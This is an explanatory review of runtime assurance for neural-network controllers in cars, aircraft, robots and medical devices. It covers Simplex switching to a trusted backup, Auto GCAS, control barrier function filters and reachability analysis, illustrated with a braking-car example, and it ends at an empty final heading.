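# Runtime Assurance of Learned Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems

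## Learned controllers and the problem of keeping them safe

Runtime assurance is the practice of keeping a machine safe while it runs, by checking the commands of a controller that nobody fully trusts and overriding them when necessary. The machines are cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes that software controls through sensors and actuators, such as cars, aircraft, medical devices and power plants. Engineers first built such overrides for human pilots and conventional software. They now want them for learned controllers, which turn observations into commands using a rule produced by training rather than written by an engineer. The rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical weights are adjusted during training.

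Systems built this way can perform very well. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of roughly 50 million miles driven by Waymo robotaxis, which had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fighter in tests, with a human pilot in the cockpit who can take back control by flipping a switch. Such a switch is useful because a controller with a good average record can still issue a bad command.

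### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. Sensors measure the plant, the controller turns the measurements into a command, actuators carry the command out, the plant moves to a new state, and the sensors measure again. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, model the plant with a state equation. In its step-by-step form it reads

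x⁺ = F(x, u)

where x is the state (the list of numbers that describes the plant at this moment), u is the command, F is the physics, and x⁺ is the state one step later. The controller is a function too. Call it π, so that u = π(x). Putting one into the other gives

x⁺ = F(x, π(x))

and this equation has no free input left. In a model without chance, the starting state now fixes the whole run. Safety therefore belongs to plant and controller together. The same car can be safe under one π and unsafe under another.

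A small example will serve throughout. A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its controller issues a new command every 0.1 s. The state consists of two numbers, the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The command is an acceleration a between −8 and 2. As long as the car is moving, each step gives

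v⁺ = v + 0.1a
d⁺ = d − 0.1v − 0.005a

Under full braking from speed v, the car stops in v/8 seconds at an average speed of v/2, so its stopping distance is v²/(2·8), which is 25 m at 20 m/s.

These equations assume the controller knows the true d and v. A real controller relies on sensor readings, which are often processed by a second trained component, such as a network that locates the obstacle in a camera image. If that network places the obstacle at 60 m when it is closer, even a flawless braking rule will brake too late. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) uses the broader term learning-enabled component for any functional part of a larger system that is derived from data, including perception. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to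 systems that contain large language and vision models. Information can be lost or change meaning at every boundary between sensing, planning and acting, so a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

### What training changes

An engineer could write a rule by hand that makes the car brake fully once the remaining distance falls to the stopping distance plus a margin. Anyone can read that rule, debate the margin, and work out what the car will do at 20 m/s or 35 m/s.

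In a learned controller, weights set by training take the place of a written rule. The training is commonly done by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and training makes the commands that led to reward more likely. In imitation learning, the controller is fitted to an expert's recorded commands. Musau (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, studied neural controllers trained by both methods and took the results as a reason to monitor such components while they run.

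The first difficulty is that reading a network's weights does not explain its behavior. Lu and colleagues point out that a deep network has a great many continuous parameters, that learned components share no common internal structure, and that a supplier may keep the internals secret as intellectual property, leaving the test engineer with only inputs and outputs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that a single network running from pixels to steering commands risks "black box failures", and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo is describing its own system here, and it says the checking layer is also AI-based, so someone must still show that this layer deserves more trust than the system it checks.

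A learned controller can also be unreliable in situations its training data didn't cover. Suppose the simulator never let the car approach an obstacle faster than 15 m/s. At 20 m/s the network will still return a number between −8 and 2, with no indication that it is a guess. Formal guarantees can have the same limitation. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind safety claims for cyber-physical systems, lists "no distribution shift" as one of them, meaning that what the system observes in operation follows the same statistical distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. A guarantee that rests on this assumption can be valid for the model but no longer apply on the road once snow changes what the car observes.

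Even extensive testing can cover only a tiny fraction of a learned controller's possible runs. Suppose a controller makes 100 decisions in ten seconds of driving. Even if the surroundings could vary in only two ways at each decision, with a vehicle ahead either braking or not, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible runs, or about 10³⁰.

Statistical testing does not require coverage if the test runs resemble ordinary use, but it is slow when failures are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND examined the case of road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence (quoted in Smith, *Autonomously Driven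 Car Kills Pedestrian*, 2018). At the human rate, that distance would bring three deaths on average, so the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's cars have now covered nearly that distance without a driver. Over those 271 million miles they had, by the company's count, 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Injuries are common enough for such a comparison, at 77 per 100 million miles according to the RAND report. Deaths are harder to assess. The 275 million miles are sufficient evidence only if nobody dies in them and, strictly, only if the system stays the same throughout, which it does not if the fleet receives new software along the way. In the mailing-list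 thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the safety researcher Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said that later work had found many limits to this kind of calculation as evidence of acceptable safety. The reply was that the arithmetic is still correct for the crude question it addresses. Both points seem right, but neither helps someone who has to test such a system.

Aviation has a far stricter requirement. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial standard under which a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", around one in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft, so flight testing cannot establish it.

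### Safety properties and goals with a deadline

Keeping a system safe presupposes a statement of what safe means. For the braking car it is that d stays above zero, always. This is a safety property: it requires that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the idea its standard form. Treat a run σ as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every run outside P has some finite beginning σᵢ such that no continuation β brings it back:

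σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

A crash violates a safety property because it happens at an identifiable moment and no later driving undoes it. A liveness property instead requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination. However long the car has wandered, it might still arrive, so no finite part of the run can refute the claim. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) notes that observing a finite beginning of a run can always falsify safety but never liveness. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, as "arrive without crashing" illustrates.

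For a controlled machine, this definition of safety must be stricter, because once the machine violates a constraint it is too late to act. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car still meets the constraint of not hitting the wall, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They therefore call a state safe only if it belongs to a set of states that all meet the constraint and that the system, under its controller, never leaves.

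A goal with a deadline sits awkwardly between the two kinds, and the standard example is Mountain Car. According to Farama's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the documentation for the version in a widely used library of training tasks, it goes back to Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis of 1990. An underpowered car stands in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Lu and colleagues write the motion as

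pos(t+1) = pos(t) + vel(t)
vel(t+1) = vel(t) + 0.0015·ctrl(t) − 0.0025·cos(3·pos(t))
ctrl(t) = f(pos(t), vel(t))

with position between −1.2 and 0.6, velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, and the command between −1 and 1. The function f is the learned controller. The car starts at rest at position −0.5 and must reach 0.45 before step 110.

At full power the engine adds 0.0015 to the car's velocity per step, while gravity subtracts 0.0025 on the steepest part of the slope. Gravity is stronger than the engine wherever cos(3·pos) exceeds 0.6, between roughly −0.31 and 0.31. The car therefore has to back up the left-hand hill first and use the speed it gains on the way down to carry it over. Lu and colleagues used a pre-trained neural network that missed the deadline from this start.

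Formally, the deadline turns the goal into something close to a safety property. "Reach the hilltop eventually" is a liveness property, but once step 110 has passed with the car still in the valley, no continuation can meet the deadline. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a good thing required within a certain time "has many characteristics of safety". One could even add the clock to the state and forbid every state in which the clock has expired and the car is short of the hilltop.

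In practice the two cases still differ greatly. The braking car can stop safely and stay safe, whereas a Mountain Car that stops has failed. Mountain Car's violation also appears only when time runs out, perhaps dozens of steps after the command that made it unavoidable, and no position on the hill is bad in itself. Every good solution includes driving left, away from the goal, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the car moved left would be wrong about all of them.

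The deadline is also a design choice. Farama's version allows 999 steps, starts the car at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4, and updates the position with the new velocity, whereas Lu and colleagues use the old one. A slow controller could pass in Farama's version but fail under a 110-step deadline. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) likewise defines failure on this task as not reaching the target within a fixed number of steps, with a controller trained by a different method. Such settings determine which runs count as failures and therefore what there is to explain.

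### Three questions

People who say they want a learned controller to be safe may be asking for quite different things.

They may want to know whether the system is about to become unsafe. This question concerns the present state and the next few seconds, and the answer has to arrive before the next command, which for the braking car means within 0.1 s. The answer is useful only if something can act on it, such as a simpler, trusted backup controller that takes over from the learned one.

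Another approach is to try to prove the system safe before it runs. The proof must cover every run from every permitted starting state, but days or weeks are available to compute it. However, it applies only to a model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues note that the complexity of neural controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees of this kind, and Zheng and colleagues still report in 2026 that formal verification has severe scaling problems when applied directly to large models.

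The last question, asked after a failure, is why it happened. Answering it means asking how that particular run would have gone if something in it had been different. The theory of actual causality addresses this kind of question. An actual cause is an event that brought about one particular outcome, as opposed to a general tendency such as "wet roads cause crashes".

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If an override stops the car 4 m from an obstacle, the engineers still do not know why the network did not brake. Nor does a full explanation of one crash guarantee that the next drive will be safe. The research is divided along similar lines. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* draws its literature from control, verification and runtime assurance, but not from failure diagnosis. Lu and colleagues, who studied the causes of a learned agent's behavior in Mountain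 Car, looked at work in explainable AI and formal methods that tries to explain what learned agents do. They wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, "these strands of work have yet to connect to actual causality".

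## Switching to a trusted backup controller

Engineers can let an untrusted controller run a machine, such as a car, if a simpler, trusted controller can take over in time. The standard design is the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that its first users wanted to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while the machines kept running. A decision module between the two controllers and the machine passes on the command of one or the other at every cycle.

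Everything depends on which states the backup controller can still rescue. These states form the recoverable set. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and that the backup never leaves. With β for the backup's rule, the second condition reads

x ∈ R ⇒ F(x, β(x)) ∈ R

For the braking car, β is full braking, and R is the set of states in which the remaining distance d exceeds the stopping distance v²/16. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 25 m, so the car is recoverable 26 m from the obstacle but not at 24 m.

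### Two cycles of the braking car

Each cycle has three steps:

1. The learned controller reads the state x and proposes a command u.
2. The decision module uses the model to compute the next state, F(x, u).
3. If that state lies in R, the module sends u to the actuators. If not, it sends the backup's command β(x).

The module has to test the next state because a car that is recoverable now may not be after one more bad command. For example, a learned controller that has missed the obstacle may keep proposing full acceleration.

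| Time | Distance left | Speed | Used by one cycle of acceleration | Then needed to stop | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 30.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 2.01 m | 25.50 m | 27.51 m | accept |
| 0.1 s | 27.99 m | 20.2 m/s | 2.03 m | 26.01 m | 28.04 m | reject and brake |

The first proposal is reckless, but the module lets it through because the backup could still stop the car in time afterwards. The second would leave 5 cm too little room to stop, so the backup brakes while the car still has 27.99 m. It needs 25.50 m to stop, which leaves about 2.49 m.

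Switching to the backup controller can change the command more than necessary. Here, an acceleration of 1.8 m/s² would have passed the second check, but the command drops from 2 to −8 m/s² within a tenth of a second. Hobbs and colleagues note that such jumps can wear out actuators and that passengers notice them.

### The safety argument

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle is an induction over cycles. The car starts in R. Suppose it is in R at cycle i. If the module accepts the proposal, the next state is in R, because that is what the module checked. If the module rejects it, the backup acts from a state in R, so the next state is in R by the definition of R. The car is therefore in R at every cycle, and R contains no unsafe state.

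The design is attractive because this argument does not involve the learned controller's rule π. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the safety proof gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when that controller changes. But the argument relies on assumptions about everything else in the loop, and any of them can fail.

The model F has to be accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 6 m/s² instead of 8, the car needs 34 m to stop from 20.2 m/s, and it hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. Engineers can allow for such differences by adding a disturbance w to the model and accepting a command only if the next state lies in R for every w within a stated bound. The backup must then be able to keep the state in R under all those disturbances, and the proof holds only for disturbances within the bound.

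The decision module also needs a correct state x, so errors from a learned perception component can make the whole scheme fail. If a network places the obstacle 3 m farther away than it is, the module makes the same two decisions as before, and the car hits the obstacle because its margin was only 2.49 m. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from every distance reading. With a 3 m allowance, the module treats 30 m as 27 m, rejects the first acceleration and brakes at once. If the reading was correct, the car brakes earlier than necessary and stops 5 m short of the obstacle. Stale readings have a similar effect, since at 20 m/s a delay of one cycle misplaces the car by 2 m.

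Finally, the decision module, the backup controller and the switch to it must work correctly and finish within the control cycle. They must be verified as strictly as any other safety-critical software, which is why advocates of Simplex keep them simple.

### Auto GCAS

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against human error. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), written for the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with stored terrain data. When that path would meet the terrain plus a buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The pilot takes the place of the untrusted controller, and the roll and pull-up are the backup. Designers don't have to specify the recoverable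 set in advance, because simulating the backup shows whether the current state belongs to it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 rescue in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9g, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in 12 incidents since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated, so the lower one may be older. The system is still in use. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing F-16 components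 for it in March 2026.

Its designers worried a great deal about needless interventions. They ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. A 1995 study tested what pilots would regard as interference by having them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a margin of 1.5 seconds. A recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare before the aircraft would scrape the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

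Auto GCAS is also designed to stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If it stayed active with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The saves are strong evidence that an automatic backup can work in daily service, but weaker evidence about learned controllers. A trained pilot rarely brings an aircraft to the edge of the recoverable set, whereas a network trained to fly as efficiently as possible might fly along that edge for hours, where small errors in the model or the sensors matter more.

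### When nobody can verify the backup

A backup controller that applies full braking is easy to analyse, but one that has to steer fifteen aircraft away from one another is not. For nonlinear plants, there is no general method for building a provably safe backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore check the backup's plans instead of requiring the backup itself to be safe.

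In one design, the backup produces a sequence of commands, starting with the one the main controller just proposed. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the plant stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever. If the module accepts the sequence, it stores it and executes the first command. If it rejects the sequence, or runs out of time to check it, it continues with the one it stored earlier.

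For the braking car, the first plan is "accelerate for one cycle, then brake to a halt". It needs 27.51 m of the available 30 m, so the module accepts it. The second plan needs 28.04 m, and the module rejects it. The module then executes the rest of the first plan, which is to brake. The outcome is the same as before, but the braking plan could have come from another neural network.

The safety proof now uses induction over the stored plans. The module begins with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so safety holds whatever the two controllers do. A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a theorem they call transparency. Under this theorem, the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave some safe plan available, the backup always finds such a plan when one exists, and the module accepts every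 safe plan.

They tested the design in simulation, first on robots that start evenly spaced on a circle and have to swap sides. Both controllers planned ten steps ahead by numerical optimisation, which can fail to find a good answer. With 12 robots, the module overrode the main controller 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. In a run with seven robots, the backup itself produced paths that crossed, and the robots got out safely by following the stored plan.

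The second test used a detailed model of the F-16. The main controller flew every aircraft straight towards the far side of a circle, so they would all have met in the middle. The backup consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that has mostly been analysed with two aircraft at a time. When these networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. In a run with 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart as they fell into an unprogrammed pattern something like a roundabout.

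In the four-aircraft run, both versions were safe, but the checked version kept the aircraft much closer to the main controller's routes. It let them pass 1,600 feet apart, while the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. A system that checks an actual plan can intervene later than one that follows a cautious general rule.

The design requires less proof but more computation. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor had to simulate all 15 in turn, checking a one-minute plan would take about 16 seconds, while the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. A late check is not dangerous, since the stored plan continues, but the main controller would have to hand over control more often. The F-16 runs also assumed a model without disturbances. For the seven robots, whose equations are linear, computing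 every state that disturbances could lead to took about 2 milliseconds. A group of F-16s is a large nonlinear system, and Mehmood and colleagues say that the same calculation is currently intractable for such systems.

A plan also has to end in a safe state, and not every plant can stop. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so the initial plan for the F-16s was to fly in circles indefinitely.

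### Giving control back

Once the backup has taken over, the system needs a rule for when the learned controller may return. Handing control back as soon as a proposal passes the check can cause repeated switching and leave little margin for error. In the braking example, after one cycle of braking, the car is 26.01 m from the obstacle at 19.4 m/s. Another burst of full acceleration passes the check because it would leave the car 24.06 m away, with 24.01 m needed to stop. The car accelerates and then has to brake again, and its spare distance shrinks from 2.49 m to 5 cm. The induction still holds, but passengers would find the ride unacceptable, and a small error in the model could now cause a crash.

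After a switch to the backup, early versions of Simplex kept the main controller off until a person turned it on again. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control automatically. Under the first, the system simulates the learned controller for some steps ahead and returns control only if the controller would not trigger another switch in that time. Under the second, the system waits until the plant is well inside the recoverable set before returning control.

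The Neural Simplex design also retrains the network while the backup is in control. At each step the network still computes a command, but the plant does not carry it out. A simulation predicts the command's effect, and the training algorithm gives a large penalty if the command would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set.

They tested it on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, for a total of 70,974 steps, and each step yielded one update to the network. They then tested the network without the backup, before and after retraining, from the same 1,000 starting points. Runs that ended with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped less, presumably because the retraining concentrated on situations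 the rover got into. Because the obstacles never moved, the results give little evidence of how the network would perform on unfamiliar terrain. The retrained network also still issued an unrecoverable command in 8 of the 1,000 runs, which is far too often to remove the backup.

The second case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and it gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it did so in none. The backup can only turn off the pump, because a controller cannot remove insulin already in the body. A state is recoverable if blood sugar will stay above the lower limit with no further insulin, and that prediction depends entirely on the model of the patient. Turning off the pump does nothing against high blood sugar, so the guarantee covers only low blood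 sugar.

Phan and colleagues also found that a backup can spoil the training of the controller it protects. They trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum while a backup replaced every unrecoverable command, and the networks learned only from the replacements. When tested without the backup, these networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. Networks penalized for their own bad commands gave none, so retraining can make a failure rare without revealing its cause. A learned controller apparently needs feedback on its mistakes, even those the backup keeps from reaching the plant.

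### Two systems on real hardware

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex into two physical machines. In both, a single circuit board ran two isolated software environments, one for the neural network and one for the backup and the monitor. If the neural network's environment crashed, ran late or was hacked, the other could keep running.

The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that balances on the end of a motor-driven arm. Its designers approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where P is a matrix found by optimisation. The backup takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and hands back control once it falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup recovered it. The slowest cycle measured took 3.98 of the allowed 4 milliseconds.

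Because of those limits, the monitor tests the present state but not the next one, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pole out of the recoverable set before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires checking the next state too. They left that check out because time was short and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they never saw the problem occur. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but the case for safety then rests on experience instead of the induction.

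The second machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor using laser distance measurements. The researchers defined three zones around it instead of computing a recoverable set. The outer two had speed limits of 1.5 and 1 m/s, and the innermost required a full stop. The researchers set the zone distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's commands, to as much as 2 m/s, the zone limits held down its speed and the rover finished the course.

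The zones at the sides were kept small because larger ones would have caused constant false stops in a corridor only two metres wide. The researchers considered this acceptable because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. But that limit was part of the learned controller, which the architecture is designed not to rely on, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover still passed that test, but the case shows how easily a safety argument can come to depend on an assumption about the learned controller, even when it was meant to avoid one.

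### Standards and certification

Aviation normally requires developers to show before deployment that each function meets its safety requirements. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes runtime assurance as an alternative to this design-time assurance for complex functions, including ones that, in the words of its introduction, "have not been developed to traditional aerospace standards". The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, but the current one has dropped "unmanned" from its title. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the current edition also allows designs other than Simplex.

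Regulators, not ASTM, approve aircraft. An employee of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), co-wrote the paper in which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the reasoning behind the revision, but that does not commit the agency to accepting it. In slides for the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) described the goal as a standard good enough for the FAA to let developers keep changing a learned function without recertifying the whole aircraft. Zheng and colleagues still list the certification of systems that change after deployment as an open research problem.

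Cofer's team demonstrated the approach on a taxiing aircraft that used a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line. Because an aircraft stopped on a runway is itself a hazard, the backup could slow the aircraft as well as stop it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. To provoke failures, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon. The monitors, which used satellite positioning, inertial sensors and conventional image processing, intervened in time. Cofer nevertheless asked whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. If they cannot, Simplex only moves the verification problem to the monitor and backup.

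Zheng and colleagues still give Simplex a central place. In their plan for systems with large language and vision models, Simplex closes the gap during operation that testing and proof before deployment leave. The untrusted part may now be the whole chain from perception to planning rather than a single network. It can propose anything, but it controls the machine only while a monitor finds that the conditions for trusting it still hold. They also warn that a switching threshold derived from tests remains empirical evidence, and that building it into the monitor does not make it a guarantee.

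The backups they suggest include emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed. Each gives up some or all of the task for safety, which works when the requirement is to avoid something. It does not work for Mountain Car, where a car that stops has failed. The backup would have to reach the hilltop in the remaining steps, and if a simple, verified controller could do that, there would be little reason to use the learned one. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues recommend using a simple controller without runtime assurance if it can do the job.

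## Correcting or blocking unsafe commands

Whereas a backup controller temporarily replaces the learned controller, a safety filter leaves it driving the car and changes only its unsafe commands, usually to the nearest safe one. Like the Simplex decision module, the filter must determine from which states the car can still be kept safe. An engineer can provide a formula for these states, a computer can calculate them in advance, or the filter can search for a safe maneuver at every step.

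### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is a formula that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. For the braking car, take the distance left minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/16

At 30 m and 20 m/s, h is 5 m. The filter limits how fast this reserve may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When h is large it may fall quickly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, prove that a system obeying this condition never leaves the safe set. Solving the inequality shows why: h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. Some earlier versions demanded that h never fall anywhere, which would have made the car brake fully at any distance from the obstacle.

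The distance falls at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so

dh/dt = −v(1 + a/8)

and the condition becomes

a ≤ 8(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 the limit is 8(5/20 − 1) = −6, so the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more. With α = 5 the limit is 8(25/20 − 1) = 2, so the car may accelerate fully.

The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller proposed, u_L:

minimise (u − u_L)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the actuator limits

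For many vehicles and robots, the constraints are linear in u and the objective is squared, so this is a quadratic program. Computers can solve small quadratic programs quickly. Ames and colleagues mention related programs running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars. The braking car has only one command, so the answer is the smaller of the proposal and the limit.

| α (per second) | Limit on the command at 30 m | Distance at which a car holding 20 m/s must start to slow |
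|---|---|---|
| 1 | brake at 6 m/s² or more | 45 m |
| 2 | brake at 4 m/s² or more | 35 m |
| 5 | accelerate at up to 2 m/s² | 29 m |
| 10 | accelerate at up to 2 m/s² | 27 m |

A small α makes the filter intervene early and gently, but also blocks many safe actions. With α = 1, the car is not allowed to hold 20 m/s at a distance of 40 m, although it needs only 25 m to stop. A large α makes the filter intervene later, more abruptly and with less room for error. With α = 5, the filter accepts the first burst of acceleration, as the Simplex module did. It then requires braking at 3.1 m/s² in the next cycle and 5.5 m/s² after that, whereas the Simplex module went straight to 8 m/s².

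The constant α cannot be arbitrarily large, because the proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. With α = 20, the filter would let a car 26.9 m from the obstacle hold 20 m/s for another cycle, leaving it 24.9 m, which is 10 cm less than it needs to stop. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, prove a step-by-step version for simple robots, which requires α times the length of a cycle to be less than 1. For the braking car, α must therefore be below 10.

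Finding a suitable h is harder than running the filter. Setting h = d does not work because the distance falls at rate v whatever the command is, so changing the command cannot affect whether the condition holds. The stopping-distance term makes dh/dt depend on the command. It also accounts for braking capacity, so full braking makes dh/dt zero and the condition permits at least one command wherever h is zero or more.

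Ames and colleagues encountered the same problem in simulated adaptive cruise control. Their first barrier kept the gap to the car ahead, in metres, above 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. It worked, but it required harder braking and acceleration than passengers find comfortable, so they derived another barrier that included the force limits. For lane keeping, their barrier is the distance left to the edge of the lane minus the distance needed to stop the sideways drift, which is the same form as the braking car's barrier.

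If the barrier function h does not account for the actuators, the quadratic program may have no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for linear systems that detect this problem in advance, including cases that no choice of constants can fix.

A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar. When the robot reaches the pillar, the permitted command nearest to "straight ahead" may be to stand still, which would leave the robot stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, and filtered systems that circle forever or drift without limit.

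### Calculating the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the hand-written formula with a calculation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game between two players. One player chooses the commands and tries to keep the plant out of the unsafe states, while the other chooses the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or another aircraft's moves, and tries to force it in. The disturbance player can respond to each command immediately, so if the controller wins, the plant stays safe even under the worst-case disturbances.

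Let ℓ(x) be the present distance to the unsafe states, and let V(x) be the smallest distance that occurs during the run if both players play perfectly. The plant can be kept safe exactly when V is positive. A solver starts with V = ℓ and works backwards in time through the equation

∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w) = 0

where f gives the rate of change of the state and w is the disturbance. The solver lowers V wherever the disturbance can bring the plant closer to danger, and never raises it again. The maximising command is also the best evasive action, so the calculation yields a backup controller along with the safe set.

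For the braking car without disturbances, ℓ is d and perfect play is full braking, which stops the car at a distance of d − v²/16 from the obstacle. V therefore equals h, and finding it required no guessing.

V can take a long time to compute because the standard method stores it on a grid over all the state variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the car's two variables and 10²⁴ for a drone with 12. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six variables.

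Small reachability problems can now be solved much faster. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours computing one solution and then look up its values during operation. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that re-solves a standard three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second and a four-variable one 61 times a second. On a small computer meant for robots, it solved the three-variable problem 66 times a second on a grid with 41 points per variable. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the solver is limited to two to four.

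Researchers train a neural network to approximate V for larger systems. Oh and colleagues did this for a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities. The resulting filter greatly reduced violations but did not prevent them all, because the network was sometimes wrong about which states were safe.

### Finding a backup plan at every step

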